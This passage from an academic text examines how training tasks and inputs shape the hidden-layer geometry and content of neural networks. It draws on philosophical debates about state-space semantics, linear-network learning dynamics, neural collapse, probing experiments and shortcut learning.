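Churchland originally gave a meaning to each axis of the space, much as the microfeature view gives one to each hidden unit. In 1998, the colour experiments led him to propose instead that a point's content depends on its position among all the other points that have content, and on its causal relations to stable features of the environment.

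The causal link between inputs and activations is essential for identifying what a cluster represents. Suppose a layer has five colour clusters, all equally far apart. Exchanging any two leaves every distance the same, so there are 120 ways to match the clusters to the colours, and we can't tell from the distances alone which cluster is red. Laakso and Cottrell's method avoids this problem because the researcher already knows which input sample produced each point and uses this in the comparison.

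Fodor and Lepore remained unpersuaded in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999). They had argued for years that the theory assumes the sameness of meaning it is supposed to explain, because two people's concepts can occupy the same position only if their spaces have the same dimensions, and the dimensions are the same only if they have the same meaning.

In one example, two people's concepts of a rock agree on hardness, colour and weight, but one person also has a dimension for animacy and thinks rocks are much more animate than turtles. It is hard to believe that they have similar concepts of a rock, even though the concepts match on every dimension they share. On this view, adding a dimension can change the content of everything in the space.

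Fodor and Lepore argue that a method for comparing layers of different sizes compares the wrong spaces, because the dimensions of a hidden layer are units rather than meanings. The method might show that two brains with different numbers of neurons are in similar states, but showing that those states have similar *contents* requires a further argument.

They also doubt that similarity of content would be useful even if someone could measure it. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. Explaining what people do raises the same problem. A person who wants a diamond and knows where to get one will go there, but a person who wants a diamond and knows where to get a good imitation may well stay home. The explanation works only if the desire and the belief are about the same thing.

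Their strongest objection is to the causal part of the theory. If a dimension such as redness gets its content from its causal relations to red things, the concept *dog* could get its content directly from its causal relations to dogs, and its position in the space wouldn't be needed to explain that content. Churchland could reply that causal relations alone leave too many candidates for what a concept represents. But a concept's position among other points doesn't obviously select the right candidate either. The training task might, but his formulation doesn't mention it.

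### When a match is enough

Shea thinks the objection about size depends on treating every hidden unit as a dimension of meaning. If clusters carry content instead, layers of different sizes can share contents. The patch network with a copied unit is a simple example, since its three units group the inputs as the original two did.

Shea also takes Fodor and Lepore to argue that contents can't be similar unless they can also be identical. He agrees, but doesn't see this as a problem. Two networks with the same architecture, starting weights, samples and order of training would get a similarity score of exactly 1, so identical content is possible, even if rare in practice. It is easier to get under the cluster rule, because two clusters have the same content whenever the rule assigns them the same property.

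This reply to the objections defends a narrower theory than Churchland's. The example of the animate rocks doesn't apply to Shea's clusters, because they aren't concepts and their contents don't depend on a person's other beliefs.

Fodor and Lepore ask for an argument that networks with similar states also have similar contents. Shea answers that the test compares networks that give the same outputs for the same samples, so if they also group those samples in the same way, nothing remains that could make their contents differ. On this view, a high score on the test is sufficient for shared content, provided that the networks form clusters.

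A match between hidden layers is good evidence of shared content only if the samples separate the properties that the clusters might represent. In the fruit example, the fruit-sensitive and plate-sensitive networks produce the same points for the training photographs, so their score is 1, but by Shea's own conditions only the fruit-sensitive one represents citrus. Similarly, with enough training, the sequential colour networks might develop hidden layers that match those of networks that receive light readings, but the sequential networks would still respond to a blue sample entered at position 50 in the list as if it were red.

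Two layers can have the same contents without matching. When the citrus and edible-skin clusters swap places, each cluster still contains the same fruit, so the rule assigns the same contents. Two networks can also share some clusters and differ in others, which lowers the score for the whole layer but doesn't change the contents they share.

Tiffany (1999) reads state-space semantics as a way to identify vehicles, and argues that the theory needs another theory to supply their contents first. Shea replies that a researcher can find the clusters in a single network and needs to know only which sample produced each point, not what the point represents. Tiffany also thinks Churchland is committed to conceptual role semantics, on which a state's content depends on its relations to the thinker's other states. That would follow if states had to match in position to match in content, but Shea denies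 that they do.

Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that the colour experiments can't answer Fodor and Lepore's worry about people with different histories, because people learn different things about the world, whereas these networks all learned from one set of samples. Shea reports that Calvo Garzón also claims a different set of samples, or even a different order, would almost certainly change the arrangement of points. The order may not matter much, since Laakso and Cottrell shuffled the samples on every pass in their second experiment, and ten networks with five hidden units still agreed at 0.929 on the real encoding. The point about different samples is a serious problem for Churchland, who makes position part of content, but less serious for Shea, who uses distances only to find the clusters.

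### Content from resemblance

Some philosophers give geometry a larger role. A map represents a region partly because distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground. On a structural-resemblance theory, a hidden layer similarly represents a domain because relations among its states mirror relations among the things they represent. Robert Cummins holds that a representation's content is intrinsic to it and doesn't depend on how a system uses it. On that view, inputs and training shape the structure of a hidden layer, but the structure alone determines the content.

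Townsend's *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method and applied it to a wide range of new networks. Networks trained to sort colours developed consistent arrangements that matched the structure of human colour judgements and depended on the task. In networks trained on faces, however, the relations between face categories could vary from one network to another and did not always reflect intuitive similarities between faces.

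Townsend takes the colour results as support for structural resemblance, but the contrast with faces suggests a more limited conclusion. A likely explanation is that reflected light already gives colours an order, while a network can learn to tell faces apart without putting similar faces close together. If so, some tasks and inputs produce resemblance to the domain, but a network can succeed without it.

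Resemblance, like correlation, is too easy to find to determine by itself what a hidden layer represents. The distances between a few colour clusters might match the distances between a few towns, but the clusters don't represent towns. Something else has to connect the structure to colours, and the obvious candidates are the inputs that activate the clusters and the training task.

Simms (2004) argues in *Form and Content in Mental Representation* that resemblance is not the only source of content. Minds have to represent abstract properties, combine representations and keep track of things as they change, and Simms thinks representations that don't resemble their objects often do these jobs better. He accepts that other representations may work by resemblance.

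### Do large models converge?

Neuroscientists face the same matching problem when they compare a model's units with recordings from a brain. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed a framework for testing whether two systems arrange their responses in the same shape. According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, there are now many competing measures, and machine-learning researchers most often use centered kernel alignment. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that similar shapes can mislead researchers about mechanism, and think this may explain contradictory findings about how closely deep networks resemble primate vision.

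In 2024, Huh and colleagues used a measure of this family to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. For each model, they calculated how similar its internal activity was for each pair of inputs, which gives a table of similarities called a kernel. They then compared the tables of different models. The tables of larger and more capable models matched better, even when the models had different architectures or were trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models are converging because they all approximate the same underlying reality.

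This goes well beyond the colour experiments, where every network had the same task and samples. If models with different training do converge, the particular task might affect a hidden layer's geometry less than results from the small networks suggest.

Layer size alone can raise a similarity score. Suppose two unrelated layers respond at random to ten inputs. For each layer, we make a 10-by-10 table of the similarities between its response patterns, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. Each pattern has a similarity of 1 to itself, and the squared similarity between different patterns averages 1/n in a layer of n units. If we then treat each table as a list of 100 numbers and take the cosine between the two lists, the result is about 10/(10 + 90/n). That is 0.36 for layers of five units and 0.99 for layers of a thousand, although neither layer has learned anything. The larger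 layers score higher because both of their tables are 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 everywhere else.

Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that larger models have more opportunities for accidental matches. When they corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. Some local similarities remained, so they proposed an "Aristotelian" view that models converge on more limited structures useful for their tasks.

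Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even genuine alignment wouldn't show what the models represent. The disjunction problem arises again here, because two systems can organise their inputs in the same way without that organisation determining which of several correlated properties a state is about, or when the state is mistaken. They accept that alignment could show that models learn similar statistical structure, but not that they represent reality as it is.

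They also think Gröger's results show that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. That seems to confuse two problems. Accidental matches are measurement errors that a better measure can correct, but the disjunction problem remains even when the measurement is perfect, as it does for the two fruit networks with a score of 1.

Landau and Keren use teleosemantics to suggest a different kind of study, which would identify the states that carry content and examine what they contribute to success or failure at particular tasks. In the case of the blind bats, distances alone couldn't show whether the states of two language models represented bats or what people write about them, since the models' hidden layers could match exactly either way.

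## Mathematical analysis of how task and inputs shape a hidden layer

Comparing trained networks shows how their hidden layers turned out, but not why. For some very simple networks, researchers can calculate the hidden layer from the training data and so separate the effects of the targets from those of the inputs.

This work goes back to Hinton's family-tree network. As Rogers and McClelland (2003) recount in *Semantic Cognition*, David Rumelhart simplified Hinton's design, and the resulting network learned broad categories before narrow ones, much as children do. A later network of this kind was trained on the properties of living things. Its hidden layer first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived this order in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, extending the approach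 of *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

### Four items and seven properties

The network is a deep linear network, which has a hidden layer but no activation function. An input x produces the hidden pattern h = W¹x, which produces the output ŷ = W²h, where W¹ and W² are the two sets of weights. After training, a single layer could compute the same output. During training, however, the change to each set of weights depends on the current values of the other, which makes learning much more complicated.

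The example below uses their four items and the pattern of ones and zeros from their simulations. Each item has its own input unit, as in the family-tree network, so the input codes contain no similarities between items. The targets are seven properties.

| Target property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
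| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Learning depends on the training data only through two matrices. Each entry of Σˣ is the product of two input units' values, summed over all the items. Each entry of Σʸˣ is the product of a target property's value and an input unit's value, summed in the same way. (Saxe and colleagues use averages, but sums keep the numbers simple.) Only one input unit is on at a time, so Σˣ has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Σʸˣ is the table above.

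The singular value decomposition splits Σʸˣ into separate patterns, or modes:

Σʸˣ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

In each mode, the vector v gives every item a position on some distinction, the vector u gives the target properties that go with that distinction, and the singular value s measures how strong the pattern is. (The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row.)

| Mode | s | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
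|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The names in the first column are ours. In the second mode, u is 0.58 for "moves", −0.58 for "has roots", 0.29 for "flies" and "swims", −0.29 for "has bark" and "has petals", and 0 for "grows".

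### Broad distinctions come first

Let a be the strength with which the network has learned a mode. If training starts from small random weights and proceeds in small steps, a changes at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ. Here τ is a time constant, equal to 1 divided by the learning rate. The solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where t is the number of passes through the items and a₀ is the starting strength. Growth is slow at first because the rate is proportional to a, and it stops when a reaches s. A mode with a larger singular value therefore takes off sooner.

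With a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 100, the network half-learns the shared mode after 149 passes, the animal–plant mode after 215 and the last two modes after 345. A network with no hidden layer, starting from zero, would half-learn all four after 69 passes. The order therefore depends on the hidden layer as well as the data.

The equation also gives each item's hidden pattern. The pattern's coordinate on a mode is √a multiplied by the item's entry in v. The canary's entry for the animal–plant mode is 0.5, so its coordinate on that mode is 0.5√a. We can calculate the distances between patterns from these coordinates.

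| Passes | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 300 | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| 400 | 1.22 | 1.57 |
| Limit | 1.41 | 1.65 |

The animal and plant clusters are clearest around pass 200, when the canary is 2.6 times as far from the oak as from the salmon. By the end of training, this ratio has fallen to 1.2. So even with the same items and targets, how strongly a layer clusters can depend on when training stops.

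The calculation also predicts that the output "flies" for the salmon will mistakenly rise to 0.38 at around pass 260, before falling back to its target of 0. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, like the belief that worms have bones. Around pass 260, the hidden layer separates animals from plants but barely separates the salmon from the canary. If the salmon's hidden state represents *animal*, that state is correct, and the mistake comes from the output weights, which give the salmon the outputs of a typical animal.

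### The same inputs with different targets

Suppose we replace "moves" and "has roots" with "small" (canary and rose) and "large" (salmon and oak) and leave everything else alone. The singular values stay the same, but the second mode now puts the canary and the rose at 0.5 and the salmon and the oak at −0.5. At pass 200, the canary is 0.32 from the rose and 0.83 from the salmon. The inputs are the same as before, so the new grouping is due entirely to the new targets.

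If we instead train the network on all nine properties, the animal–plant mode and the size mode both have a singular value of 1.73, and the network learns them together. After training, the canary is 1.65 from both the salmon and the rose, and 1.86 from the oak, so the animals no longer form a cluster. The difference between animals and plants is now a feature direction without clusters, as nationality probably was in Hinton's network.

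Another difficulty is that the equal singular values make the decomposition non-unique. We could replace the two modes with one that contrasts the canary with the oak and another that contrasts the salmon with the rose, and they would fit just as well. We therefore have no mathematical reason to favour *animal* as the distinction the network has learned.

For larger datasets, Saxe and colleagues worked out when a network learns a category at all. Suppose a category has Kₒ items and K_f properties, among Nₒ items and N_f properties altogether. An item in the category has each of the category's properties with probability p, and all other pairings of item and property occur with a lower probability q. The category's coherence is

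C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f/√(NₒN_f)

and the network learns nothing about the category unless C is above 1. If the first fraction is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties has a coherence of 1.26. With only 20 items it drops to 0.63, and with 20 items and 80 properties it is back at 1.26. So whether a distinction leaves any trace depends jointly on how many training items fall under it and how many target properties go with it.

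### Inputs with a structure of their own

Similarities between real inputs also affect the hidden layer. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derive the joint effect of the task and these similarities for four classes of item: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. They average the hidden patterns for each class, then subtract the circle average from the square average, once for red items and once for blue. The cosine between the two differences, α, is 1 if shape has the same feature direction in both colours and 0 if the two directions are at right angles.

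Inputs and targets have such a score too. Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape alone, so that α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). At the end of training, a linear network with one hidden layer has

ν(hidden) = √(ν(inputs) × ν(targets))

Suppose ν is 0.25 for the targets. If every class has its own input unit, ν is 1 for the inputs, so ν is 0.5 for the hidden layer and α is 0.33. If ν is also 0.25 for the inputs, α rises to 0.6, even though the targets are the same, because α depends on both the inputs and the targets.

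In a network with several hidden layers, the early ones stay closer to the geometry of the inputs and the later ones move towards that of the targets. With three hidden layers and one input unit per class, α in the last layer is 0.48 instead of 0.33. Yang and colleagues found the same trends in small image networks that didn't satisfy their assumptions, one of which is that the output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden layer. The formula describes the limit of very long training. From very small starting weights, α can come close to 1 and stay there for a long time before it falls to its final value.

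The hidden layer also depends on the activation function. Many modern networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In theory, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, an S-shaped function gives results much like those of a linear network, but ReLU makes the hidden layer depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. When the targets have no interaction, a linear network always reaches an α of 1, while a ReLU network does so only if ν is at most 1 for the inputs. When the interaction dominates the inputs, the ReLU network's two shape directions end up nearly opposite.

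*Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to theories of feature learning, describes a limit of very wide networks in which similarities between hidden patterns depend only on the inputs. Training such a network on different labels would leave those similarities unchanged. Whether the task shapes a hidden layer therefore depends on the network and how it is trained.

### Neural collapse

If "moves" and "has roots" are the only targets, the singular value for the difference between canary and salmon is 0, so a changes at the rate −2a²/τ and shrinks towards 0. The two animals end up with the same hidden pattern because the task doesn't require the network to tell them apart.

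Large image classifiers do something similar. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks with three standard designs and seven datasets, and kept training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. They looked at the last hidden layer of the best network for each design and dataset. The images in each class gathered ever more tightly around their class mean. The class means became equally far from the overall average and from each other. Measured from that average, the cosine between any two means approached −1/(C − 1), where C is now the number of classes. For ten classes that is −0.11. By the end of training, the networks nearly always chose the class whose mean was closest to the image's hidden pattern.

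This is much better evidence for clusters than NETtalk's tree of averages. The collapse also doesn't seem to be a sign of memorising the training set, since the extra training raised accuracy on new images by a median of 0.35 percentage points.

But these clusters correspond to output classes, which is a difficulty for a theory in which clusters represent something else. If the fruit network's hidden layer collapsed, its citrus and banana clusters would merge because both kinds of fruit require the same output, leaving no cluster to represent *citrus*. The collapse also removes groupings of classes. When all the class means are equally far apart, *cat* is no closer to *dog* than to *truck*, so a similarity tree would have no meaningful higher branches.

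Errors also become less informative. If a collapsed network mistakes a dog for a cat, the dog's hidden pattern is closest to the cat mean. On the natural reading of the clusters, the hidden layer and the output are then both wrong, which leaves little room for the possibility raised by the grey patches, that one could be right while the other is wrong.

But the result has a limited range. Papyan and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer of classifiers with equally large classes, and the collapse was never quite complete. Earlier layers could still keep lemons apart from bananas. Elman's word-prediction network could never have reached the stage they studied, because the next word can't always be predicted correctly. NETtalk's sounds should not end up equally spaced either, because their targets share features.

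### Many hidden layers for one task

The hidden patterns for the four items assumed small starting weights. More generally, if A is the matrix with the strengths a on its diagonal and V and U collect the vectors v and u, the weights can be

W¹ = Q√A·Vᵀ and W² = U√A·Q⁻¹

where Q is any invertible matrix. Q cancels out when the two layers multiply, so it doesn't affect the output. With small starting weights, Q is close to a rotation, which leaves all distances alone. In Saxe and colleagues' simulations, two networks that started from small random weights developed nearly identical similarities between items, although their individual units behaved differently. Two that started from large random weights developed different similarities and still gave the same outputs. If Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks started from small weights, this would help to explain why they agreed so well.

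We can also choose a Q that shrinks the animal–plant direction in the hidden layer to a tenth of its size and makes the output weights applied to it ten times larger. The network's output stays the same for every input. But the canary is now 1.01 from the oak and 1.41 from the salmon, so a similarity tree would start by joining an animal to a plant. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that linear networks allow almost any hidden arrangement for a given task, and illustrated this with an arrangement whose points form an elephant.

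This is a problem for Shea's argument from generalisation, because the altered network lacks the animal cluster but generalises exactly as well as the original. Braun and colleagues likewise show that minimising the error on a second dataset doesn't force a linear network to adopt a hidden geometry that reflects its task. Shea does list falling into the same clusters as a separate condition, and these results show why researchers have to measure it rather than infer it from the network's performance.

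Keeping the weights or the hidden activity small does favour a task-specific geometry. In the altered network, the squared weights for the animal–plant mode add up to 173, compared with 3.5 in the original, so random disturbances to the weights do more damage. Braun and colleagues proved that a network needs a task-specific geometry to tolerate noise in its weights, but not to tolerate noise in its inputs. The geometry also depends on which quantities are kept small. In their example, minimising the hidden activity and the output weights gave similarities that followed the targets, while minimising both sets of weights gave a mixture of target and input similarities.

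Non-linear networks have some of this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits and then adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network classified the training images the same way as before.

### Units or patterns

Q can also be a rotation that aligns each mode with its own unit. One unit is then positive for animals and negative for plants, whereas before the rotation that distinction may have been spread over several units. The rotation leaves all outputs and distances unchanged. So in a linear network, whether a representation is distributed over many units depends only on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. We can't use the theory to determine whether units or clusters carry content, which was one of the main points of Shea's proposal.

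In a non-linear network, the activation function acts on each unit separately, so rotating the hidden layer generally changes the outputs, and individual units matter again. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied a ReLU network that received an item and one of three contexts. It had to produce some properties that held in every context and others that held in only one. They showed that the network learned like a combination of four linear pathways, one always active and three active in two contexts each. No hidden unit was specific to one context.

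If we interpret such a unit by what activates it, it represents "context 1 or context 2", the kind of disjunction Shea objects to. The task doesn't require this grouping. According to Jarvis and colleagues, the network adopts it because, of the arrangements available to it, this one reduces the error fastest. The analysis is useful only when a few pathways can describe the network, which may not be true of larger networks.

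### From geometry to content

These results are about distances and directions, and none of the equations has a term for content. The hidden layer would be exactly the same if the inputs and outputs had other meanings, as with the two trainers of the fruit network. Even with the meanings in the table, the second mode fits *animal*, *moves* and *has no roots* equally well.

We need a further premise to draw conclusions about content from the mathematics. It could be Shea's cluster rule, or the principle behind Dretske's later theory and infotel semantics, that a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains why learning put the state to use. The mathematics suits the second premise well because it explains precisely why learning produced the state. The animal–plant mode grows only because its singular value is above 0, and that value is above 0 because certain target properties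 go together across the training items. But the mathematics doesn't establish that such an explanation determines what the state represents, so Ramsey could accept every equation and still call the hidden states relays.

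## Experiments that vary the task or the training inputs

The equations for simple networks separate the targets' contribution from the inputs', but most assume linear units and a few kinds of item. For larger networks, researchers have to separate the two by experiment. They build training data whose properties they control, change either the inputs or the task, and observe how the hidden layers change.

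### One pool of images, three tasks

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained some networks to name an object's shape, others its texture and others its colour, using images from the same pool. They generated 100,000 pictures of single objects, covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Each training set included seven of the ten values of each property and kept the properties independent, so an object's shape did not predict its colour.

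To find out what information the hidden layers carried, they froze each network's weights and trained probes on its activity. Each probe was a single linear layer that predicted one of the three properties, and guessing would give 14.3% accuracy. They also probed untrained networks for comparison, a kind of check that NETtalk's similarity tree lacked.

The probes did clearly better than chance even on untrained networks. Colour was the easiest property to read, followed by shape and then texture. Before any training, a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, one of the two standard image networks tested. Training raised the scores for the property a network had to name, unless they were already perfect. It lowered the scores for the other two properties, but they stayed above chance.

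A network trained on shape therefore still carries some information about colour. Shea's rule excludes colour from the contents of that network's clusters, because colour is unrelated to shape in these images. The experiment supports this, since training on shape weakened the information about colour. But a rise over the untrained baseline can't serve as a general test of relevance. When AlexNet learned to name colours, a task that required only colour information, the colour score in its last convolutional layer couldn't rise because it was already about as high as possible before training.

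Untrained networks are also a useful baseline for comparing hidden layers. Hermann and Lampinen compared networks using a similarity score much like Laakso and Cottrell's. The score averaged 0.624 between two networks trained on shape and 0.408 between two trained on texture. Two untrained networks scored 0.619, so a score of about 0.62 is not evidence that two networks have learned the same thing.

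### Ten classes under five labels

Neural collapse suggests that images with the same label should end up with almost the same hidden pattern, whatever they show. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 network on only the merged labels.

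Partway through training, the points in the last hidden layer formed ten groups, one for each original class. Later they gathered into five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but the two original classes within each cluster remained separate even after 1,000 passes through the training images.

To measure how much of the original division survived, Yang and colleagues had a program split each of the five clusters in two without seeing the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the ten resulting groups from the hidden activity. After they matched the groups to the original classes, it classified over 93% of new photographs correctly, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The labels used to train the network had never separated airplanes from dogs, so this division must have come from the images.

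How alike the merged classes look also matters. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection whose 100 classes are officially grouped into 20 families of related classes. A network trained on the family labels mixed up bicycles with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, but kept bicycles apart from buses and trains. A network trained on random groups of the 100 classes separated the members of each group much better.

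They also tried labels that were too fine, splitting each CIFAR-10 class into two at random. The points first formed ten groups and eventually 20 clusters, though the two halves of each original class stayed relatively close. A network can learn a random split only by memorising the training images. Under the rule, these 20 clusters have no separate contents, which is the right result because nothing distinguishes one half of a class from the other.

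The rule is harder to apply to the merged labels. If we count five clusters, the obvious property common to and distinctive of one of them is *airplane or dog*, which Shea excludes as an arbitrary disjunction. If we count ten, the candidates are natural properties such as *airplane* and *dog*. But the output doesn't depend on the difference between them, so processing topography analysis would support merging the two clusters again.

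The relevance test also has a problem here, because the *output* stands for a disjunction. If arbitrary disjunctions don't enter into causal or constitutive laws, then strictly nothing is relevant to whether a photograph shows an airplane or a dog, and the hidden layer has no content. It would be more sensible to count a property as relevant if having it is one way of satisfying the label. The hidden layer would then represent *airplane* and *dog* separately, and only the output would combine them.

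This makes neural collapse less of a problem for the fruit network, whose citrus and banana clusters could remain as two parts of one larger cluster. That might not happen in every kind of network, since Yang and colleagues found the finer structure in two families of image networks, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG.

### Grammar that the task never needed

Researchers often infer from a probe's success that the network uses the property for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this inference by making the property useless. Their networks classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they selected 69,652 in which the main verbs were all in the past tense. Because the tense never varied, telling past from present couldn't help with the task.

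For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally many pairs from the full collection. They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using new sentences in the past and the present. They did the same for whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and for its object. One type of network, which reads each sentence in both directions and averages its hidden states, gave these results:

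| Property probed | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained with the property held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The control wasn't perfect, because an automatic parser selected the sentences and its labels matched the standard ones only 88–89% of the time. The parser probably let in a few present-tense sentences, but they are unlikely to explain scores this close.

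Much of the information came from the word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. The networks had started with vectors already trained on a large body of text. When they started with random vectors instead and trained on the full set of pairs, the score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, which is still above chance. The score still didn't depend on whether the task could use tense. With random vectors and training sets of equal size, it was 63.8% for ordinary pairs and 63.1% for past-tense pairs.

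In an artificial version of the task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to classify whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the answer. Networks with smaller hidden layers kept less of this information and did the main task just as well, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason networks keep it.

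A probe is in effect a new output layer that the researcher trains on a separate task, predicting some property from a hidden layer's activity. Its success shows only that a later layer *could* extract the property from that activity. A failure can be more informative, because a network is unlikely to rely on a property that no suitable probe can detect.

Shea's rule works well for the past-tense networks. Because past tense is common to all the clusters, it isn't distinctive of any of them, and the rule doesn't assign it to any. A network trained on ordinary pairs could have a cluster that represents tense, even though a probe would get nearly the same score on that network as on a past-tense one.

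The word vectors were first trained to fit how often words occur near one another, and tense mattered for that task. If content depends on a network's whole training history, the past-tense networks may have inherited a representation of tense that they didn't need for their second task. The rule covers only one training set and one set of outputs, so it needs an addition for networks that learn in stages.

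### Tanks, light and an easier cue

The best-known story about a network that learned the wrong thing is about a tank detector that distinguished morning light from afternoon light. Shea takes the story from a 1993 book by the philosopher Andy Clark and attributes the work to researchers at the Stanford Research Institute. The story includes no accuracy figures or description of the hidden layer.

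In shortcut learning, which is well documented, a network solves its training task by using a property that doesn't reliably go with the intended one elsewhere. Hermann and Lampinen studied this with images in which two properties coincided. If every triangle is red and every red object is a triangle, for example, a network can use either property to name the category. When shape and colour coincided, probes could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network but shape much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. When shape and texture coincided, probes could read shape better than texture. In each case, the property that probes read better after training was the one they already read better in an untrained network.

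They then tested whether an easy feature could dominate a hard one even when the easy one was less reliable. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. The first 16 carried the easy feature, which a single layer of weights can extract. The other 16 carried the hard one, which depends on how digits combine, just as whether two patches differ depends on both patches. The hard feature matched the correct label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

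When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the best policy was to ignore it, because if the two features err independently, the hard one is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree. Yet the researchers found that the network relied more on the easy feature when they tested it on inputs where only one of the two still predicted the label. The network could learn the hard feature, since it relied on that one when the easy feature predicted the label poorly.

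Probes could reliably decode the hard feature from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it, but they could decode the easy one even when it was useless. A digit or a colour may therefore be decodable just because it passes through from the input, whereas a complicated combination of digits is unlikely to be decodable unless the network has learned to compute it.

Like the white-plate cluster in the fruit example, a cluster of morning photographs in the tank network would have no content under Shea's conditions. It would represent neither *tank* nor *morning light*, because the network failed on new photographs.

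The network with the binary digits differs because it keeps succeeding. If it used only the easy feature, it would still be right on 80% of new inputs drawn in the same way. Any explanation of that success has to mention the easy feature, so there is a good case that the hidden layer represents it.

Whether Shea's rule allows this depends on how we read "relevant". The researchers chose inputs so that each feature matched the label a certain percentage of the time. Neither feature causes the label or is part of what the label is, so on a strict reading even the hard feature is irrelevant. On a looser reading, a stable correlation is enough, and both features qualify. The looser reading seems necessary, because otherwise the rule would give no content to many networks trained on artificial data.

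A drawback of the looser reading is that it makes the content of a hidden state depend partly on whether a correlation holds beyond the training set. If armies only ever put tanks in the field in the morning, morning light would reliably indicate tanks, and the same network would succeed on new photographs. Its cluster would then represent *morning light*, even though its weights and training set were exactly the same.

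### Equally useful but not equally visible

In the shortcut experiments, the features competed to predict one label. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed this competition by giving each feature its own output. The input was again 32 binary digits. One output was trained to give the value of a single digit, and the other to give whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The trained network got both right on every new test input.

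They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. To do this, they predicted each point in activation space from the feature's value alone, and calculated

share explained = 1 − (average squared distance from the prediction) / (average squared distance from the overall mean)

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the single digit (the easy feature) explained over 50% of the variance in the hidden state, and the odd sum (the hard feature) only around 5%. Because variance is a squared distance, a tenfold difference in variance means that the easy feature moves the hidden state about 3.2 times as far as the hard one. The output weights can make up for this by being larger for the hard feature.

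A simplified layer with two units shows how this affects clustering. Suppose the digit sets the first unit to 3 or −3, and whether the sum is odd or even sets the second to 1 or −1. The four possible states are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). A similarity tree first joins states that share the digit, which are 2 apart, and then joins the resulting pairs, which are 6 apart. No branch contains just the odd sums. Along the two directions of greatest variance, the real network's points also formed two clusters that depended only on the digit.

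This is a serious problem for Shea's rule. With two clusters, one represents that the digit is 1 and the other that it is 0. Neither cluster represents *the sum is odd*, because that is not true of all the samples in either one. Yet the network computes whether the sum is odd perfectly for new inputs, and it has an output used only to indicate this.

Dividing the samples into four clusters doesn't help. Two of the clusters then share the feature *the sum is odd*, so it is distinctive of neither. Only a combination, such as *the digit is 1 and the sum is odd*, is distinctive of a cluster. This would be true even if both features moved the hidden state equally far. The distinctiveness test works for a layer that divides its samples in one way, but not for a layer that divides them in two independent ways at once.

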